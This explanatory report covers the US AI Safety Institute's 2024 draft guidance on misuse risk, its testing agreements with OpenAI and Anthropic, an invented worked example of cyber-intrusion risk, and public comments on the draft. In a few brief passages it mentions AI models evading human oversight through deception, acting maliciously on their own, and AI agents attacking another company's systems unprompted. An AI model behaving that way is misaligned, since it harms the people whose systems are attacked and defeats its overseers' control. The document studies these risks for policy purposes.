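# The US AI Safety Institute's 2024 misuse-risk guidance and pre-deployment testing agreements

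## What was the US AI Safety Institute, and why did it rely on voluntary measures?

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance for the companies that build them. In July 2024, it published draft guidance on how developers should manage the risk that someone deliberately uses a powerful model to cause harm. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that gave it access to their major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*).

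Neither the guidance nor the testing agreements had legal force. Developers could ignore the guidance without breaking the law, and the two companies chose to sign the agreements. Such measures are usually called soft law, meaning they set expectations without legal penalties. Soft law can change what companies do because they care about their reputation, a competitor has gone first, or they expect stricter rules if they don't cooperate. It can also give government approval to what they were already doing. Which of these happened here depends a good deal on what the institute was and what powers it had.

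### An office inside a standards agency

NIST is more than 120 years old, and most of its work has nothing to do with AI. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their measurements, and runs time services. It is a non-regulatory agency, so it cannot license products or fine companies. Firms adopt its standards when they find them useful, or when customers or other agencies ask for them. NIST had already published one general voluntary guide for AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023.

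The institute grew out of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a directive on AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Two days later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), its first tasks were to help write standards for testing AI models and keeping them safe and secure, set standards for verifying which content came from AI, and give researchers places to test models. "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up," Raimondo told the summit, as Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* reported. The administration had already relied on companies' cooperation in July 2023, when leading American AI companies made voluntary commitments on safety and security at the White House, which Raimondo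 had helped to secure.

The government decided on the institute in October 2023 but established it only in February 2024, a former staff member told the legal and security site Lawfare. Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Paul Christiano joined soon afterwards. He had worked at OpenAI and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. The former staff member described the institute's mandate as advancing the science of AI safety through guidelines, research and testing models before deployment. In May 2024 the institute published a strategic vision based, in NIST's summary, on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that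 safety depends on science.

The institute was also very small for its job. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, reported that it had around a dozen staff and $10 million in funding. The British AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) had dozens of researchers and about £100 million, though that money had to last until 2030. In November 2026 the American office still had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

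### What the executive order asked for

The guidance goes back to section 4.1(a)(ii) of the order, which gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to establish guidelines to help developers red-team their models. In red-teaming, a group of people attacks a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. The work had to include guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of "dual-use foundation models". The 270 days ran out on July 26, 2024, and the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), came out that month. The section required Commerce to write guidelines but did not require developers to follow them.

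A dual-use foundation model, in plain words, is a large general-purpose AI model that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety. The formal definition adds some technical conditions. The model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns in the data itself, without human labels), and it has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The order gives three examples of the danger:

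- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws across many targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering those requests out, because the definition depends on what the model could do without them. Testing therefore has to measure the model's underlying capability as well as how the product behaves with its safeguards in place.

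When President Biden signed the order, these dangers were largely forecasts. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in a 2023 commentary that all three were "somewhat speculative", although the best models of the time had early versions of the abilities. On that view, the order defined a class of models that may not have existed yet. The institute was writing guidance for systems it expected, and it had little experience of actual harm.

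The guidance also addresses only part of what the definition covers. It deals with misuse risk, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute defined as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. This excludes accidents, bias, the false statements that models sometimes produce, and cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions with no malicious person involved. The order's third example, a model slipping out of human control, is therefore not obviously misuse. However, misuse risk does include some harms that were already common in 2024, such as the generation of child sexual abuse material and of intimate images of real people without their consent.

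The institute treated misuse risk as depending not only on the model but also on what malicious actors want, what resources they have and how well society defends itself. For example, a model may explain a step in making a weapon to an attacker who still lacks the laboratory or the materials. A dangerous test score is therefore only a starting point for estimating risk, and two competent evaluators can disagree about what the same score means.

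### One compulsory element, and the limits of the rest

Part of the order was legally binding. In section 4.2(a), President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence, to have Commerce require reports from companies developing dual-use foundation models. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the learned parameters, which anyone stealing a model would need) and the results of red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

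This gave the voluntary guidance a possible role in mandatory reporting. Companies would have to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, they would have to report any tests they had run on a list of dangers that included biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The reporting clause did not empower Commerce to keep a model off the market because it had performed badly.

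Going beyond voluntary measures would probably have required legislation, and Congress had not acted. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still found no federal law establishing broad powers to regulate AI. Members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning artificial intelligence since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law, and nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defence legislation. Many of the more recent proposals also favoured voluntary guidelines. Opponents of broad regulation argued that the industry was already regulating itself and that new rules would slow American companies while foreign competitors caught up. Supporters argued that clear rules would reduce legal uncertainty and increase public trust in the technology.

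Congress had not authorised the institute either. Commerce had created it by an administrative change, and another could alter its scope or abolish it, according to the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*. On July 29, 2024, 50 organisations, including the Federation of American Scientists (2024), asked the Senate Commerce Committee to give it a basis in statute. After the election that November, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were pressing lawmakers to fund it and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Senator Ted Cruz, who was about to become chair of the commerce committee, was a vocal critic of the executive order. The order was also an insecure basis for the institute, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, according to the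 Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Araujo and colleagues argue that bodies like US AISI gained from having no regulatory powers, because they could stay small and expert and avoid some of the political fights that regulators attract. They also suggest why companies would open their models to an office that could not compel them. US AISI was part of the government, so a company that refused risked stronger enforcement later. The institute could also draw on sensitive information from other agencies that a private evaluator would not have.

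That is plausible, but it is an inference about motives, and the companies' lobbying is equally consistent with a less flattering explanation. A firm that expects some kind of oversight may prefer a technical partner with no power to punish it, and may want to help make that partner permanent. Critics discussed by Araujo and colleagues had a similar worry, that the institutes' good relations with industry could compromise their impartiality. The companies may have had both motives, and their willingness to cooperate is not enough to distinguish between them.

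### What companies had already published

Three leading AI developers had published safety frameworks before the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance appeared. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework the same year, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. The institute cited all three in the first draft of its guidance.

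Developers had also begun to publish system cards, which accompany a model and report its testing and safeguards. The institute advised companies to share the results of their evaluations, and cited OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 as it did so. Some of the guidance therefore recommended existing company practice. If a developer's later conduct matches the guidance, that alone is weak evidence that the guidance caused it.

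### What the October 2024 memorandum added

On October 24, two months after the agreements, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the institute the government's primary point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing of their models before and after release. If any agency concluded that a model could be used to do significant harm to public safety, the institute was to tell the developer and pass on recommendations.

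The memorandum gave the institute 180 days to pursue preliminary testing of at least two frontier models, those at the leading edge of capability, before their release. The tests had to assess whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour on its own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. The target of two models was modest, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed agreements with the institute. Testing was still "subject to private sector cooperation", so it depended on the companies' consent even though the president had ordered it.

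In the same 180 days, the institute had to issue further guidance on measuring dangerous capabilities and checking whether safeguards work. It also had to develop or recommend benchmarks (standard tests) for general abilities such as science, mathematics and coding. Within 270 days, and at least once a year after that, it had to report to the President on what its assessments had found, whether the models had needed fixes and how good the testing methods were. Other agencies had to share the results of their own AI safety tests with the institute within 30 days.

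Other agencies handled some of the most sensitive work. The Department of Energy took the lead on nuclear risk, and the National Security Agency was to build the capacity for classified tests of cyber threats. The institute was also not responsible for judging whether a system was fit for the government's own national security use. It was left with coordination and unclassified testing, which was still a large assignment for about a dozen people.

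### Timeline, October 2023 to January 2025

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- November 1, 2023: Raimondo announces US AISI at the summit in Britain.
- February 2024: Commerce establishes the institute within NIST.
- July 2024: US AISI publishes the first draft of its misuse-risk guidance.
- August 29, 2024: US AISI announces its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
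- October 24, 2024: President Biden issues the National Security Memorandum.
- January 2025: US AISI publishes the second draft.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.

The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

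## What did the July 2024 draft ask developers to do?

The first draft described a process that starts before a developer trains a model and continues after release. The developer lists the ways people might misuse the model, decides how much of that risk it will accept, tests the model, and holds back development or release if the risk is too high. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, published with the draft on July 26, 2024, described the contents as "voluntary best practices" and gave the public until September 9 to comment.

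### Objectives, practices, recommendations and documentation

In the draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute set seven objectives, which it called aspirational outcomes. It suggested 21 practices for reaching them and gave 83 recommendations on how to carry out the practices well. For every practice but one, it also listed documentation that a developer could show to the public or to selected parties as evidence that it had carried out the practice.

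Developers could replace one of the draft's practices with an alternative. The institute suggested that developers who did this keep similar records and explain why their alternative worked at least as well. This resembles the "comply or explain" rules that some countries apply to company boards, but no one had the power to require an explanation from developers.

The recommendations also vary in strength. Some are plain instructions, such as setting a risk threshold for each threat or relying on independent red teams. Others only ask developers to "consider" consulting outside experts about possible threats or leaving a margin of safety before release. Because the document is voluntary, the difference has no legal effect, but it shows where the institute was prepared to be firm.

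The institute addressed the draft mainly to a model's initial developer, because that company has the most control over what the model can do, what safeguards it has and who gets access. If a cloud company led the release, the institute expected that company to take on some of the responsibility.

### Before training: threats, thresholds and theft

Objective 1 is to anticipate misuse. The developer lists threat profiles, each of which names a capability, the people who might misuse it and the malicious task they might accomplish with it. For example, a criminal group that uses a model's programming ability to break into company networks is a separate profile from a foreign intelligence service that uses the same ability for spying, because the intelligence service has different aims and far more resources.

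For each profile, the developer then estimates how much damage would follow if the actor succeeded (Practice 1.2). The estimate includes how much the model, compared with the tools the actor already has, would increase the scale of the activity, lower its cost or make it more effective. The second draft called this difference marginal risk. The developer also estimates how often such people would try, and considers whether something outside the model would stop them anyway.

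The institute asked developers to start all of this before the model exists, which means forecasting what the model will be able to do (Practice 1.3). To make the forecast, a developer finds similar models that have already been tested, estimates how the new one will compare and states how uncertain the estimate is. If the forecast does not rule out significant risk, the institute advised developers to consider measuring capabilities periodically during development. The suggested records include both the forecast and the later measurements, so anyone who saw both could check how well the developer predicted its own models' capabilities.

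Objective 2 is to make a plan. Under Practice 2.1, the developer defines a risk threshold for each threat profile, meaning the level of misuse risk it considers unacceptable. It should weigh the model's benefits against the risk when setting the threshold, and adjust the threshold as threats and expected benefits change. A company that came to expect more benefit from a model could therefore raise its threshold, accepting more risk, and still be following the guidance.

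The developer should also write a roadmap (Practice 2.2) with goals and dates for its security and safeguards, and state in it what it will do if the risk becomes unacceptable before those protections are ready.

Objective 3 deals with model theft. A developer can filter requests and ban users only while it controls the model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the filters, and can train it further to stop it refusing requests. The institute's definition of theft also covers breaking through security to use a model without copying it. The draft asks developers to assess who might attempt theft, including their own employees, and to consider hiring people to attempt a break-in.

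Practice 3.2 is probably the most demanding in the document. Before building a model with greater dangerous capabilities, the developer should combine its estimate of those capabilities with the probability of theft and compare the resulting risk with its threshold. If the risk is too high, it should "adjust or halt further development" until it has the risk of theft under control. Unlike most safety commitments, which concern release, this practice could stop a company from training a model even if it never intended to release it.

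The objective applies only where a model's safety depends partly on secrecy. A developer that plans to publish its weights gains little by guarding them, although under Objective 5 it still has to justify the decision to publish. For other developers, Practice 3.3 recommends security in proportion to the risk, including limiting which employees can access the weights, preventing large transfers of data out of the company, and guarding against extraction attacks, which reconstruct parts of a model from its responses.

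### Measuring capabilities and testing safeguards

Objective 4 has only two practices, but they contain 16 of the 83 recommendations. Practice 4.1 concerns what the model can do, and Practice 4.2 concerns whether an attacker could get past its safeguards.

The most accurate test of a dangerous capability may take experts weeks, so the institute allowed developers to start with quicker tests. For example, evaluators who worry that a model could find flaws in well-defended software can first give it simple exercises that are run and scored automatically. If the model fails exercises that are easier than the real task, it would very probably fail the real task too, and the evaluators can stop. If it passes, they can't rule the danger out and need slower, more precise tests to find out whether it is real.

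A low score on a simple test is reassuring only if the exercises are easier than the dangerous task and the evaluators have got the best out of the model. A criminal who had the model's weights could connect it to other software and spend months improving the results. The institute therefore advised developers to test systems that they had reasonably optimised for the task, and to account explicitly for any remaining gap between their own effort and an attacker's.

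The institute offered two other shortcuts. A developer can compare the new model with an older one whose risks it already understands, and reuse the older model's results if the two perform similarly across a broad range of tests. If the new model looks more dangerous, or the comparison is unclear, the new model needs its own tests. The developer can also use a proxy task, a safe exercise similar enough to the dangerous one to support conclusions about it. In every case, the developer should keep test material out of the training data, because a model trained on the answers will score too well.

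The documentation list for this practice, one of the longest in the draft, includes the tasks used for each threat profile, a representative sample of the test data, and a description of each method detailed enough for others to reproduce. The developer would also explain how the test tasks relate to the capability it is worried about.

Practice 4.2 puts the burden of proof on the developer. To conclude that an attacker is unlikely to be able to misuse the model, the developer should verify that an adequately resourced red team has tried and failed. The institute was specific about what such a team needs:

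- It should consist of outside experts who are meaningfully independent of the developer and have no incentive to go easy on the model.
- It should have a clear goal, set in advance, and some reward for reaching it.
- It should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would.
- The developer should compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a real attacker, and allow for any shortfall when it interprets the results.

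If a red team has less time than real attackers would, the developer might compensate by giving it extra access or an easier task. This is sensible, since a company can't hire a red team for as long as a determined criminal group might spend on an attack. But nobody knows how much extra access makes up for three fewer months, so if the team fails, interpreting that result still depends on the developer's judgment about whether the test was rigorous enough.

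The institute also recommended testing different levels of access, from ordinary use over the internet to possession of the weights, to find the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. It advised developers to state how long they expect the results to hold. Once someone publishes a new jailbreak (a method of making a model behave in ways its designer did not intend), every attacker can use it, and older red-team results may no longer hold.

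### Deciding whether to release

Under Objective 5, a developer should widen access to a model only when the misuse risk is under control and, at a minimum, within the developer's own tolerance. Access ranges from letting people send requests to a model on the developer's servers through an API (an interface for outside software), to letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), to publishing the weights. Fine-tuning makes jailbreaks harder to prevent. Publishing the weights makes it much harder to monitor use or respond to abuse, and the developer can't take them back.

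The institute listed five groups of safeguards, while warning that their effectiveness varied widely and that some had costs for privacy, research or transparency:

- Changing the training, for example by removing dangerous material from the data, teaching the model to refuse harmful requests or making those refusals harder to train away.
- Detecting and blocking misuse with automated classifiers, supported by human review, and restricting the users responsible.
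- Limiting access to capabilities, for example by starting with a small audience or returning to an earlier version if problems appear. For the most dangerous models, a company might allow access only to the people who build and evaluate them.
- Controlling access to the weights, both outside the company and within it.
- Changing the development plan substantially, or not building the model, if the other safeguards are not enough.

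Most of this list was still current two years later. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, describes five practices: filtering data before training, further training afterwards, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. The first four match entries in the institute's list, and the fifth is the subject of Objective 4. Deciding not to build the model is not one of GovAI's five.

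Under the draft, developers should have reliable evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it (Practice 5.2), then decide whether to proceed with the release, modify it, delay it or cancel it (Practice 5.3). The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested that, in making this decision, developers consider a margin of safety between the estimated risk at release and the most risk they are willing to accept. An acceptable risk may become unacceptable after release as attackers learn more about what the model can do and how to get around its safeguards. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain.

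### After release: monitoring and disclosure

Under Objective 6, the developer should watch for misuse once people are using the model, while protecting users' privacy. This typically means running cheap automated checks first, then having people review the cases they flag. The developer should also plan its response to incidents and consider practising it in drills. If the weights are public, the developer can't cut off access, so it should plan how to use what it learns in decisions about later models.

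Three of the objective's five practices rely on other people to find problems. The draft asks developers to protect and reward employees who report them (Practice 6.3) and to pay outside researchers who discover vulnerabilities (Practice 6.5). It also asks them to publish a safe harbor policy (Practice 6.4), a promise not to sue outside safety researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. Without such a promise, someone who tests whether a model will help with a crime may be breaking the terms of service and can lose their account.

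Objective 7 is transparency. Developers should regularly publish reports, for instance with each major new version, on their evaluation methods and results, safeguards, relevant training data and internal decision-making (Practice 7.1). They can withhold details that would endanger the public or help people defeat the safeguards. They should also share verified reports of misuse with outside bodies such as AI incident databases (Practice 7.3).

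Practice 7.2 goes further than publishing a report by asking the developer to regularly give information about its risk management to recipients who are effectively independent of the people building and releasing the model. Those recipients must be able to hold the company to account, for example by making its failings public. They should receive at least as much detail as the draft's documentation lists contain, though elsewhere in the draft those lists are only suggestions of what a company could share.

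The institute did not say who the recipients should be or name itself as one, and it left unclear whether a company's own safety board would be independent enough. In NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), published on August 8, the institute asked how the documentation could be useful while protecting proprietary information, and what practical obstacles developers would face in meeting the objectives.

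### The measurement problems that the institute admitted

Before setting out any objectives, the institute listed seven reasons why misuse risk is hard to identify and measure:

1. Foundation models have so many uses that developers can't foresee every way to misuse them.
2. Performance on one task may reveal little about performance on another, even when the two look alike.
3. Larger models trained on more data often perform better, but nobody can predict precisely how much better or what that will do to a particular risk.
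4. The link between a measured capability and actual harm is often unclear, because an attack may also need equipment, materials or a means of distribution.
5. Methods for testing safeguards under realistic conditions are immature.
6. Some risks require rare expertise or closely guarded information that a developer may not have.
7. Evaluators can't easily imitate real attackers, who may have more time or better equipment, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical.

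These problems directly affect the most demanding practices. A threshold for harm is useful only if the developer can estimate harm from test scores, which the fourth problem makes difficult. The third problem makes it hard to forecast a model's abilities before training. The institute wanted reliable evidence that safeguards work, but said that methods for producing it were lacking. It also acknowledged that following every practice could not guarantee that nobody would misuse a model.

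The process still has some use, because a developer that writes down its assumptions gives other people something to check, and rough tests can still find large dangers. But the resulting numbers are much less certain than they look, and progress on the underlying methods was slow. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a separate draft in January 2026, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

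### A worked example: automated cyber intrusion

The following example applies all seven objectives to one threat profile. The developer, money figures and probabilities are all invented. The first draft contains no formula for risk, so the example uses a simple method from the second draft, in which the U.S. AI Safety Institute estimated how much a model would add to the harm that cyberattacks already cause.

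The developer begins with the threat profile (Objective 1). It identifies the actors as criminal groups that break into company networks for money, and the capability of concern as automating the slow parts of that work. Suppose these groups cause $600 million of harm a year, and those responsible for half of it would use the new model if they could. Then the relevant baseline is $300 million a year.

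The developer predicts from tests of an earlier model that the new one could automate work that takes up 20% of the groups' time. Each attack would then take 80% as long, so a group could carry out 25% more of them (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). The institute used the same calculation in its second draft. If harm rises in line with the number of attacks, unrestricted access to the model would add $75 million in harm a year (25% of $300 million).

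Next, the developer sets its threshold (Objective 2). It decides to accept no more than $10 million a year in additional expected harm from this threat, and plans the security and safeguards it will need to stay below that figure.

The developer then considers theft (Objective 3). It puts the chance that someone steals the model at 20% a year, and assumes a thief would pass it on to all the groups that want it. The expected harm is 20% of $75 million, or $15 million a year. That is over the threshold, so the developer delays training while it improves its security. Once it believes the chance of theft has fallen to 4%, the expected harm is $3 million a year and training can begin.

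After training, the developer measures what the model can do (Objective 4). It starts with a cheap automated test of simplified exercises. The model solves most of them, so the developer can't rule out the danger and pays for a longer test, in which specialists use the model inside an isolated copy of a company network. They find that the model automates 25% of the work. Each attack now takes 75% as long, so the groups could carry out a third more. The harm from unrestricted access rises from $75 million to $100 million a year, and the expected harm from theft rises from $3 million to $4 million.

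An independent red team then attacks the safeguards. From its results, the developer estimates that criminals using the public version could still cause 10% of the harm that unrestricted access would allow, or $10 million a year. Adding the theft risk brings the total to $14 million, so the developer postpones the release (Objective 5). It restricts the most sensitive functions to customers whose identity it has checked. After the red team tests the safeguards again, the developer lowers its estimate for the public version to 3%, or $3 million.

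| Additional expected harm per year (invented figures) | With the first safeguards | With stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From theft of the model | $4 million | $4 million |
| From misuse of the released model | $10 million | $3 million |
| Total | $14 million | $7 million |
| Developer's threshold | $10 million | $10 million |

The total is now $3 million below the threshold. The developer decides that this is a sufficient margin of safety and releases the model.

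Some months later, an outside researcher finds a way around one of the safeguards and reports it under the safe harbor policy (Objective 6). The developer pays a bounty and finds in its records that a few accounts had already used the method. It closes those accounts and raises its estimate of misuse from $3 million to $5 million. The total of $9 million is still below the threshold, but most of the margin is gone, so the company tightens access again.

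Finally, the developer publishes its threat profile, threshold, test methods and results, leaving out details that would help an attacker (Objective 7). It gives a fuller account to an independent reviewer who is free to criticise it in public.

The reviewer would probably start with the 4% chance of theft. If the true figure were 10%, theft alone would account for $10 million a year, and by its own standard the developer should not have released the model. Yet no test can measure that probability with any precision. The assumption that harm rises in proportion to the number of attacks is also doubtful. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted in the second draft that extra targets may be harder to break into, which would reduce the effect, or cheaper attacks may attract more criminals, which would increase it.

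### What the draft did not cover, and who decided how much risk was acceptable

The draft covered only deliberate misuse, not bias or accidents, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute referred developers to other guidance for some of the risks it left out. NIST released the final version of one such document, a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, on the same day as the draft. According to NIST, the companion covers 12 risks of generative AI, including false information and hateful content, and lists just over 200 actions for developers. NIST's later work on AI incidents also had a wider scope than the draft. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on malfunctions and unintended actions as well as misuse.

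The draft also excluded smaller, specialised models. The institute named sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent, among the harms it wanted to prevent. But it acknowledged in a note that some image generators are narrow models that people can misuse and that the guidance did not cover. A company could therefore make a tool well suited to producing such images without the guidance applying to it.

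The draft's most consequential omission was a standard for how much risk is too much. Under Practice 2.1, developers define the level of risk that "the organization considers unacceptable", and the tests in Objectives 3 and 5 use that level. The institute gave no figure or minimum standard, although it told developers to take account of their legal obligations. If the developer in the example had chosen a threshold of $20 million instead of $10 million, it could have trained the model with its original security, because the forecast risk from theft was $15 million. At the measured level of capability, however, a 20% chance of theft would have meant $20 million a year in expected harm. The developer would have used up its whole limit before releasing anything, and it would have learned this only after training the model.

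There were reasons to let companies choose the threshold. NIST had no power to impose a limit, and the measurement problems would have made any official figure hard to defend. But this meant two developers with the same evidence about equally dangerous models could make opposite release decisions and both be following the guidance. An outsider could object to the more permissive threshold only if the company had disclosed it.

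## What did commenters object to, and what did the second draft change?

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute published its second draft on January 15, 2025. The new draft kept the seven objectives, with some rewording, and added a great deal on how to measure risk. It also softened several of the first draft's firmest recommendations, a change NIST did not mention in its list of the main changes.

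### Asking for practices before the science exists

Much of the industry criticism started from measurement problems that the institute itself had listed. The Software & Information Industry Association, which represents nearly 400 companies, argued in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) that technical guidance and formal standards for meeting the objectives did not yet exist. It wanted NIST to supply technical guidance for every practice and to label a practice "aspirational" where it could not.

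The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, made a similar complaint in September 2024. It said the institute had described seven unsolved problems and then recommended practices that assumed someone had solved them. The Alliance thought NIST should recommend research into safety protocols instead of expecting developers to apply protocols that "do not yet exist".

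The guidance was voluntary, but SIIA was not confident that it would stay that way. Lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into law, and SIIA cited Colorado's AI law as an example. A company might then be legally required to do something that nobody knew how to do. SIIA also expected people to read "managing" a risk as reducing it to zero. It worried that detailed transparency reports would expose companies to legal liability and give attackers a guide.

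The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the long-term dangers of AI, agreed about the state of the science but drew the opposite conclusion. In its *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024), MIRI doubted that current evaluations were precise enough to guide decisions and feared that they would create a false sense of security. It argued that releasing a powerful model widely may be wrong if the developer can't tell how dangerous the model is.

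SIIA and the AI Alliance wanted the institute to ask less of developers until measurement improved, while MIRI wanted developers to be more careful until then. Better measurement would narrow this disagreement, which is about who should bear the burden of the uncertainty in the meantime. The industry argument is strongest against practices that need a fairly precise estimate of harm, such as comparing a model's risk with a threshold. It is weaker against protecting the weights, hiring red teams or reporting test results, all of which developers could do in 2024.

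The U.S. AI Safety Institute moved partway towards SIIA's position. In a note to the second draft, it conceded that some objectives might not yet be achievable, in which case the practices would mainly help developers make progress towards them. It also let developers meet the objectives in whatever way they judged appropriate and proportionate to the risk. The institute made a smaller concession to MIRI. It told developers to take the immaturity of methods into account when interpreting results, but it did not say that great uncertainty could rule out a wide release.

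### Open models and the rest of the supply chain

The other main complaint from industry concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The AI Alliance pointed out that several practices depend on a developer being able to monitor how people use a model, change its behaviour after release or withdraw access. A developer who has published the weights can do none of these things directly. The Alliance also saw little point in protecting a model from theft if the developer plans to release its weights.

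Others were blunter. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the draft focused on models from closed developers in big technology companies. A research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center (2024) complained in a personal comment that open-source AI was an "inconvenient afterthought" in the draft. The think tank TechFreedom announced its comment under the title *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models* and said the institute had ignored the benefits of open source altogether.

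These criticisms were partly unfair. The practices did fit closed models better, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute had already limited the objective on theft to models that depend on secrecy, and had suggested other ways to watch for misuse when the weights are public.

The AI Alliance also thought the institute had put too much responsibility on the initial developer. It gave the example of a text-summarising model, which carries a different risk when it summarises a local restaurant's lunch options than when it summarises potential threats from a terrorist organisation. The business that builds the application knows how the model will be used, but the original developer often doesn't. The Alliance wanted NIST either to cover every company in the chain or to ask developers to handle only the risks they were best placed to reduce.

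Five GovAI researchers (Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) also wanted open models treated differently, but more cautiously. They accepted that open models help research, allow outside scrutiny and spread control more widely. But because publishing weights is irreversible, they recommended that developers assess risks more extensively before publishing the weights of a highly capable model. They also thought developers should not publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones.

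The institute did not adopt that limit. Its changes mostly favoured the open-model developers:

- It added the words "if necessary" to the title of the objective on theft.
- It added a section on eight other groups, including cloud companies, model-hosting platforms, app stores, outside evaluators and government agencies. Hosting platforms, for example, can set terms of service that forbid misuse and report evidence of it.
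- It advised developers who publish weights to maintain a way of learning about misuse, and to work with hosting platforms against altered versions intended for misuse. The Alliance had suggested a similar feedback system.
- It recommended that developers consider offering a model through an API first, to learn about its effects before they publish the weights.

The AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". The two texts support this claim, although an advocacy group has reason to advertise its influence. The texts do not show what any particular company wanted, because the Alliance said its comment did not represent individual members' views.

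### Accidents, bias and privacy

Some commenters wanted the guidance to cover more kinds of harm. MIRI accepted that this document dealt only with misuse, but looked forward to later guidance on accidents and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It also noted that these risks overlap with misuse, because a malicious person may run a powerful model without proper precautions, or use it to speed up careless AI development, making an accident more likely.

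*Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024), from researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), likewise encouraged NIST to write guidance on risks other than misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute still excluded accidental harm from the second draft, except that an appendix on chemical and biological risk suggested organisations might also consider harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. In 2026 AI agents attacked another company's systems without any malicious user telling them to, as the evaluation organisation METR reported that August. Guidance confined to misuse would not have been enough to deal with such cases.

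The Electronic Privacy Information Center, EPIC (2024), objected to the scope for a different reason, arguing that bias and weak privacy protections are themselves a source of misuse risk. Attackers can exploit a model's biases to reconstruct parts of the model or its training data. In a membership inference attack, for instance, they study a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in the data. EPIC wanted privacy recommendations under all seven objectives, and it wanted red teams to test for leaks of personal information.

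EPIC's case is stronger for privacy than for bias. Someone who extracts personal data from a model is deliberately misusing the model, so the risk belongs in the guidance by the institute's own definition. Bias can also help an attacker, but it mostly does harm when no attacker is involved. The institute adopted neither proposal in its main recommendations.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

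Under the first draft, each developer set its own limit on risk. MIRI objected that developers should not do this alone. It wanted independent experts and the public to examine the limits, and ideally qualified third parties to set or approve them. It also asked for specific numbers, and gave the example of a promise not to release a model in a way that creates more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing more than 1,000 people.

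MIRI admitted that there was no good method for telling whether a model had crossed such a line. It therefore recommended safety cases for the most severe risks. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and nuclear and aviation companies already write them. MIRI wanted someone independent of the developer to assess the argument.

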